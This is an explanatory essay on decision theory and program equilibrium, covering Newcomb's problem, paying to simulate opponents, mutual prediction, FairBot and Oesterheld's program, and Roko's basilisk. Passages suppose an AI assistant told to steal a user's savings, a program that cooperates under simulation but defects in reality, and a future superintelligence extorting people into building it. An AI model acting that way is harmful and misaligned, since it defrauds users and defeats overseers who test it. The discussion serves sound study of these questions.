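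A suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory* may help her avoid this. An FDT agent who imagines a choice she won't make supposes a mathematical falsehood about her decision procedure. The review suggests that she could instead suppose she is the kind of agent who makes that choice, since such agents are possible. She could then see that the predictor would have filled the box for an agent of that kind, even though it left hers empty.

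### Forecasts that the agent can see

An agent who has computed the forecast is in much the same position as one who hears it from the predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a predictor can steer an agent by choosing what to tell her. If several forecasts would each come true once announced to her, the predictor can announce whichever it prefers. But the agent chooses how she responds to each forecast, so she decides which ones would come true.

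In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the contents of the larger box announce the forecast. The agent has four possible policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would come true | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000, as the predictor prefers |
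| Takes both | Takes one | Neither | No accurate forecast is possible |

The third policy, under which the agent takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, looks sensible but would let a predictor that wanted to save money leave the box empty every time and always be right. If she instead takes one box in both cases, the only accurate forecast is that she will take one box, so the predictor has to fill it. She must be willing to take only an empty box and leave the $1,000 behind, although an infallible predictor will never put her in that position.

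With the fourth policy, she makes accurate announcements impossible. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of someone trying to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A predictor that must be accurate can't announce a prediction to such an agent, though it may still be able to forecast her action if it keeps the forecast secret.

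### Choosing a policy before calculating

This suggests that the agent should choose her policy before she computes the forecast, but she will be tempted to abandon the policy once she knows what is in the box.

One way to remove the temptation is to put money at risk. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an agent who hasn't yet seen the boxes may put $1,001 in escrow and get it back only if she takes one box. Her final gain or loss is then:

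| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $999,999 | −$1 |

Taking one box is now better by $1 whatever she finds. The predictor only needs to know about the deposit, not follow her later calculations. But she must make the deposit before she computes the forecast. If she already knew that the box was full, she would lose $1,000 by committing to one box, and if she knew that it was empty, she would gain nothing.

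An agent without an escrow service has to commit herself in thought, and it isn't obvious when. If she calculates until the end and only then decides, a slower predictor can't predict her decision. One forum contributor proposed that she decide early in her deliberation, since a slow predictor might be able to follow that part. He accepted that this wouldn't help if her present reasoning couldn't influence the predictor's forecast. Deciding early also risks committing her to a foolish policy if she has hardly thought about the problem. Demski and Garrabrant raise a more general difficulty for UDT, which works only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation she might meet. A realistic agent keeps thinking of possibilities that her earlier self never considered.

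If the problem repeats, she may be able to learn not to compute the predictor's forecast. In another forum proposal, the predictor examines the agent's state in each round and fills the box only if a weak analysis is enough to confirm that she will take one box. The agent has a simple core that decides which calculations to run. If she computes the forecast and then takes both boxes in each of 100 rounds, she earns $100,000 in total. If the core doesn't compute the forecast and she predictably takes one box each time, she earns $100 million, so a core that tries both will learn to prefer the second. This works only if the core is simple enough for the predictor to understand. The contributor who proposed it thought some such limit was unavoidable, because a predictor that understood nothing about the agent could hardly predict what she would do.

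Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which not looking can replace willpower. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, whose payoffs reward accuracy, then states his true probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If Alice looks at a low card, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But Bob knows this, so when she keeps a card hidden he concludes that it is high and she loses $1, which makes her average loss 50 cents. If she never showed a card, Bob would always say ½ and she would lose only 25 cents.

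Demski and Garrabrant use the game to argue for choosing policies in advance. Alice could get the same benefit by not looking at her card, provided that Bob could see she hadn't looked. She would then never know when she had a low card, so she wouldn't be tempted to show it. Showing every card without looking would cost her 50 cents on average, so she would keep them all hidden.

### The number game

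In all these examples, the agent's knowledge makes her respond in a way that someone else can foresee. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) discusses a game of Slepnev's in which one player uses this predictability to win most of the money. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program follows UDT and can simulate the human completely.

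The human doesn't know how the program works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She expects it to predict her number and choose the best reply, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, which earns it $1. Writing 0 would earn it nothing, and anything above 1 would take the sum past 10. She doesn't write 10 because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to prefer 0 to a number that left them both with nothing.

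Soares and Fallenstein call the human's position an "epistemic high ground" and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. The program has a perfect copy of the human and earns $1, while the human's outcome model contains only the rule that the program's number will be 10 minus hers, and she earns $9.

The program would probably do better if neither player could simulate the other and both knew it. They might then each write 5, since the game is symmetric. The program would also do well if it simulated her in secret. If she wrote 5, it would write 5, and if she cautiously wrote 3, it could write 7. Simulating her costs the program money only because she knows about it and relies on the program's response.

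The program could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it predicts. People who learned of this policy would write 5 too, because writing 9 would earn them nothing. If a fraction *f* of its opponents write 9 anyway, the program averages 5 × (1 − *f*) dollars, compared with $1 for giving way to people who write 9. The policy is therefore better if *f* is below 80 percent. It earns nothing against the human in the example, who knows the program only by reputation and would write 9 in any case.

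### Paying to simulate someone

The number game gives the program its simulation for nothing. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player may pay to learn exactly what the other will do. Suppose that Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it. Bobble may instead have told the assistant to steal the lot. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in isolation and see what it does. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

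| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble, Bobble does better by stealing whenever she trusts it, so she walks away and nobody makes any money. If she can simulate it, the two still can't settle on her always simulating and Bobble always cooperating. If Bobble always cooperated, she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to steal.

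In the equilibrium that helps them both, each player randomises. If Bobble steals with probability *d*, Alice earns on average, in thousands of dollars, 25 − 125*d* by trusting Bobble blindly and 18 − 25*d* by simulating it. These are equal when *d* is 0.07. If Alice trusts blindly with probability *t*, Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and 150*t* by stealing, which are equal when *t* is 1/6. So Bobble steals 7 percent of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. On average, Alice makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000.

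Cheaper simulation doesn't make Alice use it more. If the price fell to $1,000, Bobble would steal only 1 percent of the time and Alice would make $23,750, but she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Simulation also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually steals and Alice, expecting this, walks away without paying for a simulation.

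Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers games in which the simulated player could make both sides better off than in any existing equilibrium by openly committing to a single action. Apart from some games with ties, the option to simulate then always creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. The proof assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated player can't tell it from the real interaction. Alice would also have to be sure that the program Bobble gave her was the one that would manage her money.

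In other games, simulation helps only the player being simulated. Suppose that the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simulator's payoff is listed first. The other player does better with left whichever row the simulator chooses, so without simulation he plays left, and she plays down and gets 2. If she simulates him, he can play right, knowing that she will see it and answer with up. He then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 1 instead of 2. She can end up worse off even when simulation is free and optional. The outcome without simulation is still an equilibrium if simulation is free, but not if somebody pays her to simulate.

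Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business worth 100 to each. The second partner would protect his share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and the penalty for a wrong guess is severe, so the first partner wouldn't try to steal his share. But if she could cheaply simulate his choice of password, she would steal it. He can foresee this, so he refuses to start the business. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

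Kovařík and colleagues prove that telling the helpful cases from the harmful ones is computationally hard in general, so no quick test is likely to work for every game. But they also prove that in any equilibrium of a game of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, the simulator gets at least what she would have got without simulation.

### When the simulator learns only the odds

The password would be safe if the second partner drew it at random and the simulation couldn't foresee the draw. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study simulators who learn only the other player's probabilities. They prove that this more limited simulation can be better for both players when cooperation depends on privacy.

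It is much worse at creating trust. In their version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for an investment. If she trusts it, each makes $20,000 when the robot cooperates, and she loses $100,000 to Bob when it steals. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. A robot that always cooperates would earn her trust, but so would one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and Bob makes more from that one. He can keep lowering the figure until trusting the robot is barely worthwhile for Alice, which happens when

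20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 0

or when it cooperates with probability *q* = 83.3 percent. By the time she has seen this figure, she has already spent the $2,000, so she ignores it in deciding whether to trust the robot. But she can foresee that she won't earn the money back, so she doesn't simulate. In the only equilibrium she walks away, as she would if simulation were impossible.

Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement in which cooperation earns her and Bob $10,000 each and theft costs her only $25,000. If the robot's chance of cooperating falls below about 88 percent, she prefers the safer arrangement, which is worth less to Bob, so he has a reason not to go lower. In the resulting equilibrium, he usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88 percent of the time, but 8 percent of the time he sends one that always steals. Alice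 sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes partially trusts it without simulating it. She makes about $3,400 on average, and Bob makes about $17,200.

The results change again if the two players watch a shared simulation of their whole situation before they act. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that this setup, in which simulations may contain further simulations, is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly. It concludes that any achievable outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Those outcomes include cooperation, but also some that are bad for both players.

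### Why a rational agent might pay not to know

A rational agent can ignore what she learns, so it can seem absurd that she could lose by knowing more. The walker who can foresee whether a snake will bite her is never worse off for it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer measure the value of a simulation by how much the simulator's best payoff improves when she learns the other player's action, before subtracting the cost. This value can't be negative if the other player's strategy stays the same. In the equilibrium with Bobble, the value equals the price of the simulation, $7,000.

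The objection is therefore right as long as nobody else's behaviour depends on whether she looks. The snake behaves the same whether or not the walker simulates it. In the number game and the password example, the other player expects her to look and so acts differently. She would keep the advantage of knowing if she could look in secret, but a predictor that understands her well will probably foresee that too.

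She could also simulate the predictor and then predictably ignore the result. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who chooses among policies is never at a disadvantage, because responding to each observation as it comes is one of the policies she can choose. On this view, the agent who simulates Newcomb's predictor loses money because she can't stick to one-boxing once she knows the forecast. If she could, and the predictor knew it, she could run the simulation as often as she liked and still find $1,000,000 in the box.

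This answers the objection only when the other side can recognise the agent's policy. The human who writes 9 doesn't know what policy the program follows, so the program can't improve its payoff by choosing a better one. It would do better if she believed it couldn't simulate her, and it should be willing to pay up to $4 to convince her of that if she would then write 5.

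## How can two agents predict each other without endless simulation?

In the number game, only the program could simulate its opponent. Suppose instead that two programs, A and B, can each run the other, and that both do so before choosing. A starts running B, but B begins by running A, so A is now running a copy of B that is running a copy of A, and so on. If A takes T_A steps to reach a decision and B takes T_B, then each total must include all of the other's steps plus at least one more:

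T_A ≥ T_B + 1 and T_B ≥ T_A + 1

No finite numbers satisfy both, so neither program ever finishes. A time limit would stop the regress, but neither program would get an answer. If each stops its simulation after a million steps, the copy it is simulating will still be running its own simulation at that point and won't have produced an output.

### Learning from past moves

Two agents who meet repeatedly could instead try to learn from each other's moves. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with probabilities for each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' theorem and always play a best reply. They showed that if each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses, both learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Economists say that such beliefs contain a "grain of truth".

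Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how hard this condition is to meet. In an example based on his, Carol and Dan play matching pennies every day. Carol wins if the coins match, and Dan wins if they differ. Each believes the other is following one of three strategies: tossing a fair coin every day, always showing heads, or always showing tails. Either could learn to predict an opponent who followed any of these. But the best reply to such an opponent is to watch what he does first and then take advantage of it, which isn't one of the three strategies.

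Suppose both show heads on the first day. Carol now suspects that Dan always shows heads, so she sticks with heads. Dan suspects the same of her and switches to tails. Carol has then seen one head and one tail, so her only remaining explanation is that Dan is tossing a coin. Heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so she has no reason to stop showing heads. Dan can keep showing tails forever and win every day, while Carol remains certain that he is tossing a coin.

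A longer list of strategies wouldn't solve the problem. Nachbar considers lists that don't depend on the payoffs, treat the two players alike, and include simple variants of each strategy, such as one with heads and tails swapped. If a list includes a random strategy, it must also include a deterministic one that makes only moves the random one might make. He proves that in matching pennies, no such list lets both players learn to predict every strategy on it and also find their best replies on it. For any deterministic strategy on Carol's list, Dan's list contains one that beats it every day. If Carol could learn to predict Dan's strategy, she could do better by changing her play, so her original strategy wasn't a best reply. Randomising doesn't help her, because a random strategy can be a best reply only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best replies too.

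The theorem allows players to predict each other if their beliefs are already in equilibrium when they start, and it doesn't show that they will otherwise fail, or even that they probably will. But if they start in equilibrium, learning doesn't explain how they got there. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy on a list. He finds that rational learning is then possible in an important class of games, including coordination games, in which players gain by matching each other's choices.

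Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that neither player knows exactly what the other wants, but put no restrictions on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. In their example, two people, A and B, play matching pennies for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips.

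If A were certain to show heads, a good predictor in B's place would know this and show tails, and A would then want to show tails too. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. For B to randomise, her utilities *u* must satisfy

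0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

People's tastes can vary continuously, but the moves so far could have led B to only a finite number of forecasts. The probability that her tastes satisfy an equation like this is therefore zero, so at least one player must be predicting badly. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead. In games close to matching pennies, it is practically certain that at least one player's average forecasting error never shrinks to zero.

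Players who fail to predict each other need not do much worse, because either could still protect herself by tossing a fair coin every day. The theorem applies only to players who insist on the exact best reply, and a player willing to accept a nearly best reply could toss the coin. An outside observer might also find that heads and tails come up about as often as they would in equilibrium, even though the players can't predict each other day to day.

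In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found a large class of strategies for which mutual prediction works. The class includes every strategy a computer could carry out, and the best replies to beliefs about the class. The players consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle picks one consistent set of answers, so the players don't have to simulate each other.

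Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to Wyeth and colleagues' result because their class of strategies contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because Wyeth and colleagues don't let payoffs vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can make two choices worth exactly the same. A real computer could only approximate the oracle. Its approximations would eventually reach any desired accuracy, but the computer couldn't determine when they had.

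### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code don't have to learn from past moves. Most research on such programs uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, each player chooses between getting $1 for herself, which counts as defecting, and giving the other player $3, which counts as cooperating. In dollars, with her payoff first, the results are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
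|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| She defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns $1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so in the usual analysis both defect and get $1. Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing for her. In the 1980s, game theorists found a program, now called CliqueBot, that makes cooperation stable. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most $1.

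However, a single extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that cooperation would also fail if one player wrote "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other wrote "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Looking for friendly words in the other program's code isn't safe either. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs did this, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

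A better program would respond to what its opponent does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note that simulating the opponent, the natural method, leads to the infinite regress. They study a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

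Two FairBots might seem stuck as well, since each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, shows that they aren't. According to the theorem, if arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. One way to prove the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P is true":

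1. If L has a proof, arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. L and "L is provable" together give P. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
2. By assumption, arithmetic also proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Combining the two gives "if L is provable, then P is true".
3. That sentence is L, so arithmetic has now proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and P follows.

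To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first will. So if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
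4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this result. The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because a FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. The two programs can be written in different programming languages, since the proof depends only on what they do. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

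FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning $3 instead of the $4 it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot still works if it checks only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops the mathematics for such limited programs. The search could still be hopelessly slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, too many for a program to try them all. FairBot doesn't have to run its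 opponent, but it does need a description of the opponent that it can reason about.

### Simulation that stops at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a much simpler program. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

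When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. At each level there is a chance *e* that the program cooperates without running anything, so the chain eventually stops. Each level above then imitates the cooperation of the level below it, so two copies always cooperate.

The probability of exactly *k* nested runs is (1 − *e*)^*k* × *e*, so the average number is (1 − *e*)/*e*. If *e* is 0.05, the average is 19, and more than 100 nested runs happen only about one time in 180. A smaller *e* makes the chain longer, while a larger one makes the program more generous to opponents who don't deserve it.

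Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 percent of the time and defects the other 95 percent. It earns an average of $0.95, and the defector earns $1.15. The defector would have done better by cooperating. If an opponent cooperates with probability *c*, it earns on average

(1 − c) × 1 + 3 × (0.05 + 0.95c) = 1.15 + 1.85c

which is highest when it always cooperates and earns $3. This holds only if the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation, defect in reality and earn $4.

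Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) uses Löb's theorem again to show this for a program like FairBot. But PrudentBot defects against Oesterheld's program if it requires more than 95 percent certainty that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, because Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally 5 percent of the time.

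### More than two players

The method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others unless it stops at random, each run starts an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones, so the number of simulations can grow without end. The process is certain to stop only if *e* is at least one half.

Simulating just one opponent instead, chosen at random, doesn't always work. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example with two workers and a referee. Each worker can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only himself 8. The referee can leave the payoffs alone or move 3 from one worker to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. A worker who defects alone gets 11, and he still gets 8 if the other worker defects in response. He does worse than 6 only if the referee also takes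 3 from him, which leaves him with 5. The referee therefore has to know which worker defected first. If she simulates one worker and sees him defect, he may only have been responding to the other.

Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e* and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in each earlier round by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs can't tell that they are in a simulation, and they count fewer rounds, so the process has to stop. The referee can look back over several rounds and see who defected first.

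This implements the shared simulation from an earlier section, but without a central machine. If the programs can share random numbers, they can reach any average payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them to. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that comparing texts makes possible, and Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which ones they can reach. Even with the shared list, the method can take a lot of computation. If three programs follow the procedure literally, without storing and reusing results, each additional round multiplies the number of runs by four.

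### Forecasting a program before running it

An agent can also assign probabilities to what a program will do before running it or proving anything about it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how, because it treats anything that follows from the code as already certain. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method called logical induction, which works like a betting market on statements such as "this program will cooperate". The market's prices serve as probabilities, and the method sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a program prints some distant digit of pi, the market should eventually give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent, long before anyone can calculate the actual digit.

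Probabilities don't support cooperation the way Löb's theorem does. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a substitute called NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Two NicerBots that predict each other accurately must always cooperate, because at any lower probability each would be trying to exceed the other. But NicerBot isn't the best reply to itself. If it adds 5 percentage points, an opponent can cooperate 95 percent of the time, still get full cooperation, and earn an average of $3.05 instead of the $3 it would earn by always cooperating. Accurate prediction therefore stops the regress but isn't enough to make cooperation stable.

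### Deals between minds that can't read each other

Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* gives a popular account of how two people might strike a deal by simulating each other. They face the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms and can't communicate, but each has a supercomputer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player thinks of a deal, and the other sees this in her simulation and silently agrees. Each then checks that the other will keep the deal, and both cooperate. On this account, the deal needs no trust because each player already knows what the other will do.

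The last check is difficult because what the other player does depends on what her own computer shows her. A simulation of her must therefore include her computer, which is simulating the first player, and the regress begins again. Slate Star Codex also suggests that each player could run copies of both brains and let them negotiate. That negotiation can end, but it shows only what the copies agreed to. A real player who has seen the agreement can still earn $1 more by breaking it.

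The players could make the deal work if each rolled a twenty-sided die, cooperated without running a simulation if it came up 1, and otherwise simulated the other player and copied her move. This is Oesterheld's program, and two players who followed it would always cooperate. But each would have to know that the simulation was faithful and that the real player would do what the simulated one did. So the account is right that such a deal is possible in principle, though being able to simulate each other isn't enough to bring it about.

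These methods differ in what they require when the opponent is hard to understand. CliqueBot needs the opponent's exact source code. FairBot also needs to prove something about what that code does, which Cooper and colleagues say may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Oesterheld's program needs only a copy of the opponent that it can run, so it would work on a network that nobody understands. None of these methods works if the opponent's code is secret. Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that someone who deploys an AI system without revealing how it works won't get these equilibria. He adds that people playing each other have at best a vague model of how the other's brain works, and no source code to run.

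Without the code, a player can still use an outcome model, as in Newcomb's problem. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and *b* the probability that he does if she defects. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 1 + 3b, so she should cooperate if a − b is more than one third. If the other player cooperates exactly when he forecasts that she will, she should cooperate if his forecasts are right more than two thirds of the time. A CDT agent would defect however accurate the forecasts were.

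She could estimate these probabilities from a record of how the other player has treated people like her. Slate Star Codex extends its account to superintelligences in separate universes, which have no such record and can't exchange code. They would have to work out from first principles which other minds exist and how those minds would respond to them. Even if a superintelligence could calculate that many such minds exist, under EDT it should defect unless it had reason to think they were at least 33⅓ percentage points more likely to cooperate if it cooperated than if it defected.

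## Does a threat from a mind one cannot simulate give a reason to comply?

The superintelligences in Slate Star Codex's account had something to offer each other, but other people have worried about a mind too complex to simulate that can only make threats. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. It can't send messages into the past, so its threat reaches people only through their own reasoning. Someone who concludes that such an AI would punish her for refusing may feel that she has to help build it.

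### Where the idea came from

A LessWrong user called Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Roko's basilisk*. He described a benevolent AI that would punish a few people so that others, foreseeing this, would help create it sooner and it could do more good.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's picture of an ideal AI, which would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. He based the objection on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky had proposed. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* reports that Roko wanted the AI to have a different goal, one that wouldn't let it punish people who were trying to reduce the risk of human extinction. Other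 users rejected his argument, both as a reason to oppose work on AI safety and as a reason to support it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and later called the deletion "a huge mistake", according to another wiki's article on *Roko's basilisk*.

Later discussions mostly drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent. They assume only that it has some goal it can't pursue unless it exists, and so would want people to have helped create it.

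### Why punishing doesn't pay

An early forum thread set the threat out as a game between the AI and one person. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | AI punishes | AI doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives in | 10, −1 | 11, −1 |
| Person refuses | −1, −10 | 0, 0 |

Helping the AI lowers the person's payoff by 1, and being punished lowers it by 10. Punishing lowers the AI's payoff by 1 even if she helps, although she then loses nothing more. The "punishes" column therefore makes most sense as a policy of punishing anyone who refuses, with 1 as the amount the AI loses by maintaining it.

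Whatever the person does, the AI gets 1 more by not punishing (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), so punishing is a dominated strategy. Without punishment, the person gets 0 by refusing and −1 by giving in, so she refuses. Refusal without punishment is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

If the AI could bind itself to punish refusal, and show the person that it had done so before she chose, she would give in, because she would get −1 for giving in and −10 for refusing. The AI would then get 10 instead of 0. If she were unsure about the commitment, she would do better to give in whenever she thought the chance of punishment was above 10 percent. But if she could first bind herself to refuse, and the AI knew it, punishing her would only lower the AI's payoff by 1, so it would leave her alone.

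A robber can show his victim a gun before she decides whether to comply, but the AI doesn't exist yet when a person decides whether to help it. By the time it does, she has already helped or not. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces. He called it the most blatant obstacle to the threat, because an AI that follows CDT would see that punishing people now could not cause them to have helped it earlier.

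The person doesn't need an unusual decision theory to be worried. If the AI will punish those who refuse, her refusal will cause her punishment in the ordinary way. But the AI has to reason unusually, by choosing its policy as though it could still affect what people expected of it. Yudkowsky couldn't base his argument on the first obstacle, because he had proposed a theory under which an agent may reason that way.

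### What the target has to know

In the same early thread, one commenter argued that a bargain of this kind requires the human to simulate the AI, which no human can do. Someone replied that the human only needs to know a fact about how the AI makes decisions, just as people play the ultimatum game without simulating each other. In that game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept, or can refuse and leave both with nothing. A proposer who knows that people tend to reject insulting offers will offer something like $4 or $5.

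The reply is right that simulation isn't necessary. A proposer can use an outcome model of how often people accept each offer. But she has met many people and is one herself, whereas nobody has any record of how superintelligences treat those who failed to help create them. The person facing the AI would have to get the right fact about its behavior from theory. Even if she somehow learns that the AI carries out a threat whenever doing so is worth the cost, she still doesn't know whether it will punish her, because she doesn't know whether this particular threat is worth carrying out.

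In a 2014 statement, Yudkowsky explained why that is so hard to find out. He compared the threat to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other that she will cooperate and then defecting. The AI would defect by letting people believe in the punishment without ever spending resources on it. To rule this out, the target would need very strong knowledge of the AI. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a target even if they tried.

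### Threats and bluffs

The payoff table shows how much this matters. Suppose many people face the AI. Let *s* be the share who help if it really is going to punish refusers, and *t* the share who help if it is bluffing. Per person, the AI earns

punishing: 10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1

bluffing: 11t

Punishing is better than bluffing only if the share of people who help a punishing AI, s, exceeds the share who help a bluffing one, t, by more than 1/11, or about 9 percentage points. If people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, s and t are equal. If both are 30 percent, a punishing AI earns 2.3 and a bluffing one earns 3.3, because the fear of punishment has already produced all the help it will, and carrying out the punishment only wastes resources.

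A racketeer might warn a shopkeeper that he will smash the windows of her second shop, in a distant town, if she doesn't pay. If neither she nor anyone else he deals with can ever find out what happened there, he gains nothing by making the trip. Racketeers smash windows where the neighbours will see them. Similarly, nothing the AI does after it is created can frighten anyone into having created it.

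In a later thread, a worried contributor objected that they might not need a detailed model of the AI. They recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that it could be rational to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI from another universe that cares only about paperclips, though no human has a detailed model of that AI either. The contributor asked why rough knowledge would be enough for a deal but not for a threat. On this view, only a simple core of the AI's reasoning matters. The person and the AI both ask whether punishing refusers would make people help. If they reach the same answer by the same short argument, the person's expectation might match the AI's policy, just as two calculators agree because they do the same calculation.

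This is the strongest reply to Yudkowsky, but the shared core seems too small to support it. A bluffing AI and a punishing AI would both conclude that people who expect punishment will help. They differ in what they decide next, which is whether punishing is worth it. That depends on whether the person could have told the two AIs apart, and knowing the shared core leads her to expect the same thing from both. Programs that cooperate by proof avoid this problem because each can examine what the other's code does at the last step, but she has no code to examine.

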